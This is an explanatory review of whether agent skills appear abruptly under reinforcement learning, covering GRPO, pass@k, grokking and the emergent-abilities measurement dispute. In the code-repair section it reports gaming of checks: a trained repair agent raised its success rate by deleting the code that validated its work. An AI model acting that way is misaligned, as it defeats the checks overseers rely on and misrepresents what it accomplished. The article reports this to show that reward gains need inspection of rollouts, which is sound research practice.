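# Do Long-Horizon Agent Skills Appear Abruptly in Reinforcement Learning?

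## Reinforcement learning on long tasks, and what counts as an abrupt onset

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scorer grades the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers first used it on language models mainly for single graded answers. They now also use it on agents, which are language models that work through a task over dozens or hundreds of steps, running commands, reading the output and choosing what to do next. These tasks require the agent to plan and to keep accurate track of what has already happened. Whether these skills appear suddenly or gradually during training is an open question, partly because people mean several things by "suddenly".

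Whether skills appear abruptly matters for safety testing. Evaluators who worry that a model might acquire a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, can test checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers save during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, points out that if an ability can appear after a little more training, not finding it at one checkpoint gives limited assurance about the finished model. Checkpoint tests are much more informative if abilities grow slowly, or if measurable signs precede the sudden ones.

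### An agent that learns to repair programs

Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, trained an agent on about a thousand real build failures at LinkedIn. A build is the process that turns source code into a running program. The model, Qwen3-32B, starts with the error and a suggested fix. It can call ten tools, which let it read and write files, run shell commands and relaunch the build. Each call's output is added to the model's input before it picks its next action. An attempt ends when the build succeeds, after 50 tool calls, or after 80 minutes.

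In reinforcement learning terms, the policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given everything so far. A rollout is one complete attempt. The LinkedIn agent received an outcome reward of 1 if the build succeeded and a second language model approved the change, and 0 otherwise. A dense reward would instead give partial credit along the way, such as for each test the repaired program passes. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the older single-answer training as the special case with only one step. An agent's task has many steps, and the agent sees only part of the situation (the output of its commands, not the whole machine).

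The usual way to learn from such rewards is a policy gradient. The training program samples several rollouts and compares each reward with a baseline, roughly what the model could expect to score. It then shifts the model's weights so that the actions in better-than-baseline rollouts become more probable and the actions in worse ones less so. In symbols, the update follows the average of

$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

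where $R$ is the reward, $b$ the baseline, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$. With an outcome reward, nothing in this formula picks out which of 50 actions earned the success. All of them become more likely, the pointless ones included, and only over many rollouts do the useful actions pull ahead.

In a simplified version of the LinkedIn environment, 1,000 training steps raised the agent's success rate from 7% to 27% on validation problems and from 17% to 24% on test problems. After 3,000 steps the success rate was 65%, but the agent achieved this by deleting the code that validated its work. From the reward alone, this would have looked like a large late gain in repair skill, so a rise in reward is evidence about a skill only after someone has read the rollouts.

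### GRPO and the problem of uniform failure

Much of the work on language models uses one particular policy-gradient method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network (a critic) to estimate the baseline. GRPO drops the critic. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and scores each against the others:

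$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which sets how much the update raises or lowers the probability of that rollout's actions. If one rollout succeeds in a group of four, the size used at LinkedIn, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. If all four fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

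The chance that a group contains both successes and failures depends on the success probability $p$ of a single rollout. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance of such a mixed group as $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$, where $G$ is the group size. This is close to $Gp$ when $p$ is small. With groups of four, a prompt that the model solves half the time yields a usable signal on 87.5% of visits, compared with about 4% at a success rate of 1% and about 0.4% at 0.1%. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, keeps sampling prompts until the whole batch consists of mixed groups. This avoids wasted updates but doesn't help with prompts that always fail, because DAPO discards them.

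Partial credit can help when a pass/fail reward doesn't. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on terminal tasks whose longest attempts took more than 300 tool calls. Their first campaign used a pass/fail reward and never beat the supervised model it started from. With a reward that counted how many of a task's checks passed, training raised the success rate on a separate benchmark from 49.4% to 64.0%. The system used a critic and one rollout per task, so the trouble with pass/fail rewards on long tasks is not limited to GRPO.

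### Horizon, planning, state and pass@k

The horizon of a task is the number of dependent steps it requires. The number of turns an agent takes is at best a rough guide to this, because agents can waste turns. Before training, the LinkedIn model's successful runs averaged 12 turns, while its failures often reached 30. An AI system's time horizon is a different measure. It is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

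Planning, in the strict sense, means choosing actions by forming possible sequences of future actions and judging their consequences. Success on long tasks does not prove that an agent plans. After reinforcement learning, 71% of the LinkedIn agent's tool calls launched a build and 14% upgraded a dependency (an outside software package that the program relies on). About 80% of the faults were dependency problems, so this routine worked very well, and an agent can follow it without looking ahead. State management, the other skill at issue, means keeping an accurate, updated record of the task's situation over many steps. A repair agent, for example, has to know which files it has changed and which errors remain. An agent can keep this record in the text the model reads, in notes it writes, or in its internal activations, and Zhang and colleagues describe systems that use reinforcement learning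 to train what an agent stores, retrieves and forgets.

Whether a model has such an ability at all before training starts is harder to settle than it sounds. A model that fails ten times in a row may have a success rate of zero, or of 5%; at 5%, ten straight failures happen about 60% of the time. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. For each problem, draw $n \geq k$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

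$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

then average over problems. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. A large gap of that sort means that reinforcement learning has rare successes to build on.

The turn limit also matters for agents. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) held the number of attempts at eight and varied how many turns each attempt could take. The trained models clearly beat their starting models when the limit was generous, but their lead shrank under tight limits and reversed on some tasks. The same checkpoint can therefore seem to have a skill or lack it, depending on the turn limit.

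### Sudden along which axis?

An onset is the point at which success on a task first rises clearly above its starting level. It is abrupt if the rise from 10% to 90% of the eventual gain is short compared with the flat period (the plateau) before it. Some researchers now call any such pattern grokking, though the word originally meant only a rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy is near perfect.

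"Short" has to be defined along an axis, and four are in common use: training steps within one run, model size or computing power across many runs, task difficulty, and the release dates of successive models. Evidence about one axis is not evidence about another. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (Zhu and Han, 2026) reports results along two of them for the same 147 mathematics problems, none of which a small model had solved in 64 attempts. Over GRPO training steps, the pass@8 rate climbed to about 24% by step 300 to 400 and stayed there until step 1,200. Difficulty was varied by showing the untrained model part of a stronger model's solution. Its pass@8 rate was 2.2% with no hint, 34.0% with a quarter of the solution, and 85.4% with all of it. The training curve could not have been predicted from these difficulty results.

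Whether a skill seems to appear abruptly can also depend on whether it is plotted against model size or training steps. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of small language models trained on text without rewards, with ten separately initialised runs at each size. Within a single run, the ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, but at a different moment in each run, and earlier on average in larger models. Averaging the ten runs would make the onset look gradual. Release dates are the least reliable axis, because size, data and training methods all change between products, and the gaps between releases are uneven.

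The scale of a graph can also create or remove a jump. Suppose an agent's success rate starts at 0.1% and doubles every 100 training steps until training stops at step 900:

| Training step | 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.4% | 25.6% | 51.2% |

On an ordinary vertical axis, the curve stays near zero for about 500 steps and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same height, it is a straight line. This onset is not abrupt by the definition above, because the rise lasts about 315 steps, more than half as long as the 570 steps before it. If the same process starts at one success in a million attempts, the flat stretch lengthens to about 1,560 steps while the rise still takes about 315. The onset then counts as abrupt, although the growth is as steady as before.

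A logarithmic horizontal axis, common in graphs of model size, has the opposite effect. It compresses the right-hand side, so a slow late rise looks steep. Critics have blamed this for some reported jumps. In response, Wei redrew one of the disputed graphs on a linear axis in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, and the spike remained.

### Three tests for a claimed jump

Because the definition alone can mislead, a claimed jump has to face three questions:

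1. Does the jump survive a finer measure?
2. Is the rise short compared with the plateau?
3. Did anything measurable change during the plateau?

Apparent jumps usually fail the finer-measure test because the tasks were scored pass/fail. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* argued that a researcher's choice of metric can produce such jumps, and long tasks are especially prone to this problem. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 17 models on 46 terminal tasks that took about 239 rounds of interaction on average, and graded each task by its parts. Only 6.4% of runs reached the pass mark of 0.95 out of 1, while 62.8% made partial progress that a pass/fail score would record as failure. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks but scored 0.94 on one and about 0.9 on three others, so a slightly better successor could seem to acquire four abilities abruptly.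 Other jumps still appear under a finer measure. In the Pythia runs, Baherwani and colleagues tracked a continuous quantity, the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, and it too stayed very low and then rose sharply.

A finer measure still has to measure the same ability as the coarser one. When Zhu, Jin and colleagues trained an agent on multi-turn programming, its whole-task reward rose by 0.331 while the average quality of its individual steps fell by 0.097. The trained agent was better at recovering from errors, which a step-by-step average largely misses.

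Measuring how long a rise takes requires testing each task separately and often. The later Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so a jump between two neighbouring checkpoints took less than 1% of training. The average score over a hundred tasks could rise smoothly even if the score on each task jumped. For curves across model size, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) uses a measure from earlier work called "breakthroughness", which divides the total gain by the root median square of the changes between neighbouring models. Five models that score 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 have a breakthroughness of 4, while five that score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have a breakthroughness of 99. The formula ignores how far apart the models are in size, so a gap in the series can look like a breakthrough.

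A network can still be learning while its performance is flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small transformers, the network type behind language models, on algorithmic tasks. During the plateau, the networks often formed partial solutions, and their attention (which parts of the input they draw on) moved slowly towards the pattern the task required. Intervening on attention changed how long the plateau lasted. Neither these experiments nor the Pythia runs used rewards. In GRPO, which does, a prompt on which every rollout fails contributes no signal of its own, so any hidden progress towards solving it has to come from training on other tasks.

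## Grokking: delayed generalisation in supervised training

The clearest example of a network learning during a plateau comes from supervised training, where each training example includes its correct answer. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that small transformers could memorise their training examples quickly, fail on new ones for a very long time, and then learn to solve those too.

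### The original experiment

The transformers had to fill in missing entries in tables of arithmetic, such as a table of division modulo 97. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so modulo 97 the sum of 96 and 2 is 1. Each network had about 400,000 parameters. It received every number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn what a number meant only from the equations containing it. In the best-known run, Power and colleagues trained the network on half of the division table, about 4,650 equations, and tested it on the other half.

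Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and was nearly perfect only close to step 1,000,000. For this run, the researchers left out weight decay, a penalty that continually shrinks a network's weights, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. In other runs with weight decay, the networks needed less than half as much data to generalise as they did with most other methods.

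The run is better evidence of late than of abrupt generalisation. The climb began around step 100,000 and ended near step 1,000,000, so it may have lasted several times as long as the plateau before it. The climb looks steep in the published graph because the step axis is logarithmic.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. On a harder task, combining permutations of five objects, when the networks trained on roughly 25–30% of the table, each percentage point of data removed lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points makes the time five to eight times as long. The time to memorise hardly changed. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose more or less together.

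### Inside a network that groks

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer, with weight decay, to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised these pairs early and began to answer the remaining pairs correctly after around 10,000 epochs, where an epoch is a single update computed from all the training pairs.

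From the finished weights, they worked out that the network adds numbers by rotating around a circle:

1. It converts each input $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, the position on a circle after a turn through the angle $w_k a$. The frequency $w_k$ is $2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$.
2. Its middle layers combine the two inputs using a school identity (the cosine of a sum is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines) and the matching one for the sine. The result is the position after both turns.
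3. For each possible answer $c$, the output layer computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is equal to 1 if $c$ is correct.
4. It adds up these cosines for five values of $k$ and picks the $c$ with the highest total.

For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. With $c = 37$, the remaining angle is $w_k \times 113$, which is exactly $k$ full turns, so the cosine is 1 at every frequency. A single frequency would barely distinguish the correct answer, because two wrong answers would score 0.998. Those two wrong answers are different at each frequency, so summing over the frequencies separates them from the correct one.

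To check this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies made performance much worse, while deleting everything else improved it.

The same deletions gave them two ways to follow the algorithm's growth during training. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the key frequencies remain in its output. It falls as the trigonometric algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when the key frequencies are missing. It is low if the network has memorised those pairs, and it rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm instead. Training went through three stages:

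| Stage | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low | high | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one computation, here the rotation algorithm. During circuit formation, the network gradually built this circuit over 8,000 epochs while the ordinary training and test curves stayed flat. Test performance stayed poor because the memorised answers still interfered on unseen pairs. Test performance jumped during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorised part.

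These measures explained the jump but did not predict when it would happen. Five runs from different random starting weights all finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but they went through the later stages at different times. The key frequencies also differed between runs, and the researchers identified them from the finished networks. They mention a variant that tests all 56 possible frequencies, but this still requires knowing in advance that the network will use the rotation algorithm.

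### Why generalisation comes late

A network that already answers every training example correctly can change how it does so with further training, which *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes to weight decay. The network can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident, which usually requires larger weights, while weight decay pushes the weights down. Training therefore favours whichever circuit produces the most confidence for a given total size of weights. If the general rule needs smaller weights than a memorised list to produce the same confidence, but is slower to learn, the network memorises first and switches to the rule later.

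Memorising requires larger weights with each additional example, while the rule requires weights of the same size however many examples there are. There should therefore be a critical training set size at which the two require equally large weights. From this, Varma and colleagues predicted that a network could lose an ability it had already grokked. They took networks with perfect test accuracy and continued training them on small subsets of the same data. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero and, as they had also predicted, the strength of weight decay made no difference. Near the critical size, they expected that a network might end up with a mixture of the memorising and rule-based circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs did settle at middling test accuracy, 83% in one case.

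This explanation relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues' best-known run had none. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may itself tend towards more efficient solutions, as weight decay does.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer an explanation that doesn't need weight decay. Early in training, a network can behave almost like a linear model:

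$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

Here $w_0$ are the starting weights and $w$ are the current ones. In this "lazy" phase, the network fits the training data using its initial features, which are properties of the input that it computes internally. If those features suit the task badly, the fit fails on new data. In the later "rich" phase, the network changes its features and generalises.

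This account predicts that the delay depends on how quickly features change, which Kumar and colleagues controlled by multiplying the network's output by a constant $\alpha$. With a large $\alpha$, tiny changes in the weights can fit the training data, so the features barely move at first and the delay is long. With a small enough $\alpha$, the delay vanished, including in the kind of one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had analysed. Kumar and colleagues also produced grokking without weight decay in a network whose weights grew throughout training, so grokking doesn't require total weight size to fall.

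The two explanations are compatible, and each has passed tests that weren't based on the other. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines them in a mathematical account in which training moves quickly to the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the rich one. Weight decay can trigger or speed up the drift. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relationship between weight size and delayed generalisation as still unclear.

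Other experiments show that grokking depends heavily on the set-up, so a long delay is not a general property of how networks learn rules. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the algorithmic tasks where it had first appeared. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it even in linear regression. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that a narrower range of model sizes grokked consistently as the modulus grew. At moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no sampled size showed a delay in all ten runs.

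### Plateaus without memorisation

All these accounts of grokking require a limited set of training examples. If the network sees new examples at every step, it can't do well by memorising, so its training and test losses coincide, but they can still drop suddenly. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers using fresh random pairs, the loss fell in a series of steps as the network learned one digit of the answer after another. When they restricted the same task to 700 examples, the sharp drop remained and a long gap opened between training and test performance. The sudden drop and the gap therefore have different causes, and only the gap requires memorisation.

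Gopalani and Hu's experiments on plateaus also used fresh data at every step and no weight decay. In their main task, the network reads 16 numbers and has to copy the first, then output the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. It quickly learned to copy the first number, but for the rest of its output it mostly repeated a single symbol, and its internal states at different positions became almost identical. Its attention was already shifting between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely moved.

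To find out which component caused the plateau, Gopalani and Hu retrained the network with some parts already set to their final values. The plateau disappeared when they set both the attention weights and the embeddings (the internal codes for the symbols) this way. Setting only the embeddings, or only the layers that process information after attention, left it largely unchanged. Baherwani and colleagues found something similar on a task in which each output bit depends on three of 16 input bits. The loss dropped abruptly each time the network learned which inputs mattered for one more output. When they biased its attention towards the right inputs, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

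Such plateaus may occur because a circuit has several parts, each useless without the others. Nanda and colleagues suggest this explanation for the circuit that continues a repeated sequence. One part records which symbol came before each position, and another uses these records to find what followed the current symbol last time. While both parts are rough, improving either one hardly reduces the loss, so both improve slowly. As one gets better, the other becomes more useful, and learning speeds up.

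The simulation that Varma and colleagues used to test their theory has this structure, because it represents a circuit's strength as the product of two weights, $u \times v$. The push on $u$ is proportional to $v$, and vice versa. If both start at 0.01 and each grows at a rate equal to the other's value, the product takes about three times as long to climb from 0.0001 to 0.1 as from 0.1 to 0.9. Smaller starting values lengthen the flat stretch but don't change the rise. The product therefore plateaus and then rises fast, without any memorisation or change in how the network learns.

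### Do language models grok during pretraining?

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, most of which it sees about once. Small networks grokked after repeated training on a fixed set of examples, and pretraining involves little of this repetition. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. They found no single moment at which the model as a whole began to generalise. They did find what they call local grokking, in which accuracy on particular groups of test questions jumped some time after the loss on related training texts had settled. The delay was longer for texts that took longer to learn.

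Their definitions weaken the comparison with the original experiments. They count a text as memorised once the model's loss on it is low and stable. They acknowledge that this can happen before the model has seen the text, which makes it a form of generalisation in the older sense. They also group test questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answers them correctly. This guarantees a jump in each group's accuracy, because the model gets every question in the group wrong at the previous checkpoint and right from then on. The delay is the informative finding, but ten checkpoints can measure it only coarsely.

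*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) raises the further objection that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, which makes it unclear whether the late gains came from pretraining alone. The paper instead tracks delayed generalisation in grammar, using pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. This test needs no fine-tuning because the model only has to assign a probability to each sentence.

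The evidence for sudden learning without memorisation is stronger. Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models in which single abilities jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, and copied attention patterns from the checkpoint after a jump into the one before it. Changing the patterns of just 16 attention heads (the units that determine which earlier words the model draws on) recovered most of the gain. The earlier model therefore already had most of what it needed, except the right attention patterns. However, the tests were narrow, such as predicting the next item in a repeated sequence, and the largest model had 410 million parameters.

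### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Grokking in the original sense requires a network that already succeeds on its training examples. An agent on a reward plateau is still failing at its training tasks, so there is usually no gap between training and test performance. Some researchers call the later jump in reward "RL grokking", but neither of the main explanations of grokking applies to it directly. Weight decay can't replace a memorised solution with one that has smaller weights if the agent has no solution yet, and the lazy phase that Kumar and colleagues describe ends with a good fit to the training data, which the agent also lacks.

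An agent could still grok in the original sense. If developers trained it repeatedly on the same thousand broken programs, it might memorise the repairs and only much later become able to repair new ones. To detect this, they would need to plot success on unseen programs separately from the training reward. Training would also push less strongly towards such a late improvement than it does in supervised learning. A supervised network with perfect accuracy can always reduce its loss by becoming more confident, but under GRPO, a task that every rollout solves contributes nothing to the update. Once the agent reliably solves all its training tasks, any further change has to come from weight decay or from terms that developers add to the reward.

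Hidden progress can also occur in reinforcement learning, because it doesn't depend on memorisation. A repair agent that has to find the faulty file, edit it correctly and rebuild the program can improve at one of these steps while its overall success rate stays close to zero. But it has much less to learn from than the supervised networks had. Gopalani and Hu's network received a correction for every symbol it predicted, throughout the plateau. With only an outcome reward, the agent gets no correction from a group of rollouts that all fail, even if one of them found the right file and the others didn't.

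## Jumps as models grow, and the dispute over how they are measured

The best-known claims about sudden abilities in language models compare models of different sizes, rather than following one model through training. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near the level of random guessing up to some critical size and then rises well above it. They argued that nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models.

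### Two of the original cases

On one test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute. Their scores then jumped at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at a larger scale, with 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations.

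In another test, Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, trained with up to about 5 × 10²³ operations, did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM kept essentially the same design and beat chance with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations. However, the next smaller PaLM model had only 62 billion parameters, so these results can't show whether performance improved abruptly or gradually between those sizes.

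Wei and colleagues already recognized that scoring might partly explain the jumps. If a long answer counts only when it matches the target exactly, steady improvement may not show in the score until the model gets nearly the whole answer right. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that small models' loss improved while their ordinary scores stayed flat. They doubted that this explained everything, because some jumps occurred on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers.

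### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed the scoring explanation much further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. They start from the assumption that a model's loss on each token (a word, word fragment or digit) falls smoothly as its number of parameters $N$ grows:

$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad p(N) = e^{-\text{loss}(N)}$$

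Here $c$ is a positive constant, $\alpha$ is a negative constant, and $p is the probability that the model gets a single token right. Under exact-match scoring, a five-token answer earns a point only if all five tokens are right, which happens with probability roughly $p^5$. Token edit distance instead counts the token changes, additions and deletions needed to correct the answer, which average roughly $5(1-p)$ for five tokens.

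Suppose the loss is 2 for a model with 100 million parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in size:

| Parameters | Chance of getting one token right | Average number of wrong tokens out of five | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 14% | 4.3 | 0.005% |
| 1 billion | 37% | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| 10 billion | 61% | 2.0 | 8% |
| 100 billion | 78% | 1.1 | 29% |
| 1 trillion | 88% | 0.6 | 54% |

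The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start, while the exact-match score is negligible for the first two models and then climbs past one half. A small test exaggerates the contrast. On a 100-question test, the 1-billion-parameter model would score zero about half the time and seem unable to do the task. Testing only a few large models has a similar effect at the other end of the graph.

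Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as the models grew. When the researchers rescored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly. They then generated more test questions and found that every model, even the smallest, scored above chance on exact match.

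Most other models were closed to outsiders, so they turned to published BIG-Bench results. Two of the 39 metrics accounted for over 92% of the jumps in a hand-made catalogue. One was exact match, and the other gives a point on a multiple-choice question only if the model's most probable option is correct. This answers the objection about multiple-choice tests, because a small shift in probability can turn a wrong choice into a right one. LaMDA's jumps on such questions disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

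They also created jumps on purpose in image networks. In one family of networks, the error in reconstructing pictures fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the count rose sharply.

These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created every reported jump, and the paper limits its claim to some of them. Partial credit can also reward an easier skill. For example, the last digit of 87 × 43 depends only on 7 × 3, so a model can get it right without being able to multiply two-digit numbers.

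### Partial credit on a task with several steps

Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same effect in reasoning. They wrote 50 questions about dates and 50 about zodiac signs, all in Korean. A typical zodiac question describes how several people speak to one another. The model has to infer their relative ages from Korean conventions, then work out a birth year and the matching animal, in up to seven steps. Models with the least training compute scored close to zero on final answers. Scores rose sharply among models trained with more, reaching 45% for OpenAI's o1.

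A separate language model compared each answer with a worked solution and recorded the first step that went wrong. Son and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the results of all but the five best models and used it to predict the results of those five. The predictions were accurate for every intermediate step but not for the final one. The researchers suggest that errors accumulate over the steps, which would make steady progress look like a new ability.

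Their own figures partly support a different explanation. Out of 50 zodiac questions, the models got this many right up to the last step and then to the end:

| Model | Right up to the last step | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5-32B | 11 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 |
| o1 | 28 | 28 |

The last step is a simple division by 12. EXAONE failed it on ten of the eleven questions where it got that far, while GPT-4o and o1 never failed it. Accumulated errors alone would not separate the models so sharply at the last step, so something about that step was hard for the weaker models in particular. The numbers are small, though, and the judging model may have assigned some errors to the wrong step. The models also came from different companies and differed in much more than size.

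### Thresholds that remain under finer measures

Recent overviews still disagree about how much scoring explains the reported jumps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises that the underlying measures improve smoothly and predictably with scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that scoring explains only some of the jumps, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures.

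Part of its evidence comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted abilities against pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text, rather than model size, because a small model trained on more text can outperform a larger one. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

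On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the beginning. The other four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. On these four, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

Du and colleagues checked the two sets of exam questions with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct option showed the same loss threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, began to improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement does not reflect knowledge. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on the first scores 1.5, and one that always spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below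 0.75 therefore counts as progress, and the models reached this only after the loss threshold.

They made the same objection to the LaMDA result. On the four tasks whose jumps had disappeared under the Brier score, only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance, so a smooth curve could still contain a threshold. This argument relies on their guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues had normalised the scores.

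The result supports a late onset more than an abrupt one, because scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. Du and colleagues also applied the continuous measures only to the exam questions. They kept pass/fail scoring for the mathematical problems, which require several steps of reasoning and are closer to an agent's work.

### Identical models with different outcomes

Graphs of ability against size usually show a single model at each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. In one experiment, the networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the 200 runs fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer numbers and one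 that did not.

As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the accuracy of those runs both rose gradually, but the most common outcome switched from failure to success at a particular size. A researcher who trains only one network at each size is likely to see the most common outcome each time, and therefore a jump.

If 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of runs succeed at five increasing model sizes, and each success scores 100 and each failure 0, the average score over many runs rises evenly from 10 to 90. The middle size's average of 50 can be mistaken for partial ability, although every model of that size either has the ability or lacks it. With only one run at each size, there is a 57% chance that the scores make a single jump from 0 to 100, which can come at any of four places. Nearly all the other possible graphs go up and down. The average estimates the chance that the next run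 will succeed, but it does not describe what any one model can do.

In a second task, Zhao and colleagues had networks count upwards for longer than they had in training. Over part of the range, wider networks did worse on average because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs became more accurate.

Size also had one abrupt effect. Runs that did very well at addition appeared once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but the most common outcome changed only at larger sizes. So a single failed run is poor evidence that a model is too small for a task.

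The two groups remained when the researchers measured a continuous quantity, the loss on the worst token of each answer, so exact-match scoring did not produce them.

Repeating this with large language models would cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random ones. They made 80 such copies and trained each further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored near zero and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version all scored around 25% or higher. The split therefore had more to do with learning to give a valid answer than with learning to reason.

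Learning the answer format might also explain part of the MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found. It can't explain all of it, because their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format.

Abrupt learning within each run may produce the two groups. If the jump comes at a different point in each run, as it did in the Pythia models, and training always stops at the same step, some runs will have jumped by then and others won't. If larger models tend to jump earlier, a larger share of their runs will have jumped. This explanation may not apply to the addition networks, which had already learned the lengths in their training data.

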